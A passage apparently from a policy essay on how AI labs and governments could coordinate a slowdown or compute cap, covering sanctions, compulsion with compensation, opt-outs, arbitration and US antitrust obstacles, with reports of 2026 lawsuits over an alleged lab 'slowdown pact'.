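| Export controls | Keep every important supplier on its side and track chips after sale | One supplier breaks ranks, or smugglers fill the gap |
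| Ban on assistance | Check remote customers, stop transfers of models and limit specialist help | Customers hide their identity, or researchers emigrate |
| Inducements | Provide monitored chips, money and security for many years | States doubt the promises or wait for a better offer |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Get Washington and Beijing to agree on targets | Each protects its own allies |

Sanctions may be the hardest of these to organise. If the United States and China both have to approve them, a small country outside the regime can escape punishment by staying close to either one. Inducements would be easier to agree on, but the two governments would have to keep supplying countries they might later distrust.

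Governments outside the coalition could object that denying them chips is itself coercion. They can buy chips now, and the coalition would take that option away to make them sign. Compared with what they could otherwise expect, this is a threat. A single seller's right to turn away a customer doesn't answer the objection, because a coalition of all the sellers leaves the customer nowhere else to buy.

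A better reply is that nobody is entitled to chips for a project that could kill people in other countries, so withholding them leaves an outsider no worse off than it is entitled to be. This argument applies only where that danger exists. It supports refusing to sell 30,000 chips to a buyer that rejects inspection, but not cutting off a hospital's computers or punishing a state that accepts inspections while objecting to a council led by Washington and Beijing.

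Following the Montreal exemption, the coalition could sell monitored chips to any state that keeps to the limits, whether or not it signs. The coalition would lose little safety and have stronger grounds for claiming that it wants restraint rather than obedience. A state that doesn't sign would still be following rules it had no part in writing, so it should at least be able to challenge a finding that it broke them.

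### Legal compulsion with compensation

A government can require a company to take part and compensate it for its losses. D would then have no veto, and it would receive 4 if the payment were set at its proven cost.

The United States came close to doing this with aircraft patents in 1917. The Wright and Curtiss companies held patents that other manufacturers needed, and the government wanted thousands of military aircraft. Congress set aside $1 million to acquire the basic patents, by force if necessary. Under that threat, the manufacturers formed a pool within months, in which each member could use the others' patents for $200 per aircraft. Of this, $135 went to the Wright company and $40 to Curtiss, up to a limit of $2 million each. Historians disagree about how much the patents had held up production, so the problem may have been smaller than the government claimed.

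Compulsion is most dangerous when the official who wants the project also decides whether it is necessary. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could take private homes for a redevelopment plan. The owners were entitled to compensation, but the money did not make up for a bad decision. The planned buildings never went up, and the land lay empty for years.

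A court can protect objectors by reviewing a decision before it takes effect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft law under which outside evaluators would report a severe danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. The danger would have to involve at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. A lab could contest the evidence but could not stop the process by withholding consent. The high threshold protects labs from trivial complaints, but it may also exclude some serious ones.

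American law generally requires compensation when the government takes property, but not when it regulates a dangerous activity. A duty to keep records would normally count as regulation, so D might get nothing. Paying D's costs could still be worthwhile if it made the law easier to pass or kept small providers in business. None of this helps with a country that refuses, because no legislature can bind it.

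### Opt-outs, expiry dates and arbitration

In June 1992, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7 to 49.3 per cent. All 12 member states had to ratify the treaty, so Denmark's 5 million people could stop it. The other governments left the text unchanged but agreed that Denmark need not join the single currency, the common defence policy or parts of the cooperation on justice. In May 1993, 56.7 per cent of Danish voters accepted the treaty with these exemptions.

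An opt-out lets an objector avoid the part it dislikes without anyone paying for its consent. It suits D if the regime would burden D heavily and D has too few chips to break the cap. It does not suit a lab that wants to opt out of the cap itself, because the cap protects people only if every capable lab observes it. Other participants may ask for the same exemption, and those that keep the full obligations may bear more of the burden.

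Expiry dates reassure participants who fear that a temporary burden will become permanent, as Rhode Island did. But if renewal requires unanimity, they also give every veto holder another chance to bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by letting a majority of its parties decide on an extension after 25 years, counted from 1970. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons still used the occasion to obtain promises, including a commitment to finish negotiating the test ban treaty by 1996. The majority rule gave these states influence as a group without giving any one of them a veto over renewal.

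An arbitrator can settle the payment while the regime goes ahead. In **final-offer arbitration**, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Canada has used this method since the late 1980s for disputes between railways and the businesses that depend on them, and a decision normally comes within 60 days. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 10 is a fair payment and the labs offer 4. If D asks for 51, it will lose because 4 is closer to 10, but if it asks for 15, it will win. Neither side knows the arbitrator's view in advance, so both have reason to submit a moderate figure.

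Arbitration suits disputes about money better than disputes about safety. An arbitrator should not have to choose between two unsafe inspection plans because neither party offered a better one. Arbitration may also be unfair to D if the labs choose the arbitrator or can afford much better experts.

### Why American labs cannot lawfully copy these measures

Governments can agree to restrict trade with an outsider, but competing companies that do the same may break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the **rule of reason**, weighing their benefits and harms to competition. They usually judge agreements to limit output by the stricter **per se** rule, under which they disregard any justification.

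A **group boycott**, in which companies agree not to deal with somebody, can also be illegal. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were fighting piracy, but the Court objected to a private body making rules and punishing those who broke them. Later decisions narrowed the per se rule mainly to boycotts by companies with market power or control over something that competitors need. Frontier labs and their chip suppliers could easily fit that description if they agreed to cut off a small competitor until it accepted a cap.

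Each lab may decide for itself to leave D, but if all three agreed to leave unless D joined, they would risk an antitrust lawsuit, even if their reason was safety. Antitrust law therefore protects both small objectors and reckless holdouts from some of the pressure that governments may lawfully apply.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett give the most detailed proposal for a coordinated pause among labs. A lab tests a model for dangerous capabilities and stops work on it if the model fails. Other labs are told of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all the labs resume once agreed safety thresholds are met. Among the versions that Felstead compares, those that bind the labs more firmly carry more legal risk.

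A court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. An engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to pauses that respond to monitored, catastrophic risks, since most of the people in danger are not customers of the labs. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the prospect of years of litigation before learning whether a court agreed.

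Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on pace. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that accepted properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats. That statement does not necessarily cover agreements about when to develop or release models. The article also advises companies to check whether a safety scheme would shut out competitors, which is a real danger if large labs write standards that only they can afford to meet.

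### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models, which would leave subscribers paying the same price for a product that improved less than it would have under competition. They want triple damages and an injunction, and hope to represent other subscribers nationwide.

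The plaintiffs' evidence in the Sherman Act lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact is almost entirely public. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

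It is far from clear that the companies agreed to slow anything. Praising an essay does not mean accepting a limit, and embedded evaluators, the step Altman expressly adopted, do not restrict output. The complaint also concedes that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, and several weeks of joint work may have produced more than public praise.

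The plaintiffs leave the companies some lawful alternatives. They do not object if one company slows down on its own, Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also do not oppose asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

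SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied its bid to separate itself. The central question of whether labs may agree to slow down was still before the court on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). The court had scheduled an initial case conference for 23 December.

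The suit could affect bargaining between the labs whether or not it succeeds. An injunction would let four subscribers stop a private pact that all the labs had accepted. Meanwhile, a lab that doesn't want to slow down can cite the suit as its reason, and its competitors will struggle to tell whether it is sincere.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that on 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Meta, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX's AI business and Anthropic from developing anything more capable than their best current models. Such an order would bind all five companies whether or not they consented, and they would not be conspiring by obeying it. The plaintiffs' claim is unproven, and the order would be hard for a judge to supervise.

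### Exemptions and mandates

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He was referring to the worry that established companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors.

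Most of the antitrust specialists whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The specialists were a selected group answering a business lobby's question, so their views may not represent the profession, but they came from across the political spectrum.

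Existing law only partly protects labs from antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint research a rule-of-reason review and limits damages to actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, under a public process with a time limit. Without a new law, labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

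An antitrust exemption would let willing labs cooperate, but the unwilling could still hold out. Felstead favours the kind of statute that would make every developer stop at the same danger threshold. Such a statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem and prevent any lab from demanding something from the others in return for its consent. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei's November proposals include another binding rule, which would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

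Even under a mandate, labs could face an antitrust lawsuit if they privately agreed to stay out of a market or to wait longer than the law required. A mandate also takes longer to obtain than a private agreement, and it can be as unfair to a small company as a standard written by its competitors. The legislature could reduce that unfairness by exempting developers too small to reach the threshold and by letting a court hear a company's objection before an order takes effect.

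The table compares the devices for D, starting from a payment of 51. The speeds and risks are rough judgements.

| Device | D's payment | Speed | Risk of overriding a sound objection | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 if the cap works without D, otherwise still 51 | Immediate once adopted | Medium, but low if it binds only those who join | US Constitution, sovereign bonds |
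| Blocking minority | Depends on whether a lab will join D in refusing | Immediate once adopted | Lower, if others share the objection | Council of the EU |
| Formula for proven cost | 4, if the labs can commit to it | Months for an audit | Low, unless losses are hard to prove | Montreal Protocol fund |
| Spare provider | At most 10, if using the spare costs 10 | Years to prepare, then fast | Low | Intel and AMD |
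| Measures against non-parties | 41, if staying out costs D 20 | Months or years | High, unless outsiders that comply are exempt | Montreal Protocol, Rhode Island |
| Compulsion with compensation | 4 | Often years to pass a law, then fast | High without review by a court | Aircraft patents in 1917 |
| Opt-out | 0 | Months | Low for D, but others may lose protection | Denmark and Maastricht |
| Expiry date | Less for a shorter burden, but D can ask again if renewal needs its consent | No delay at the start | Low | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
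| Arbitration | Close to what the arbitrator thinks fair | About two months | Low for prices, higher for safety disputes | Canadian railways |
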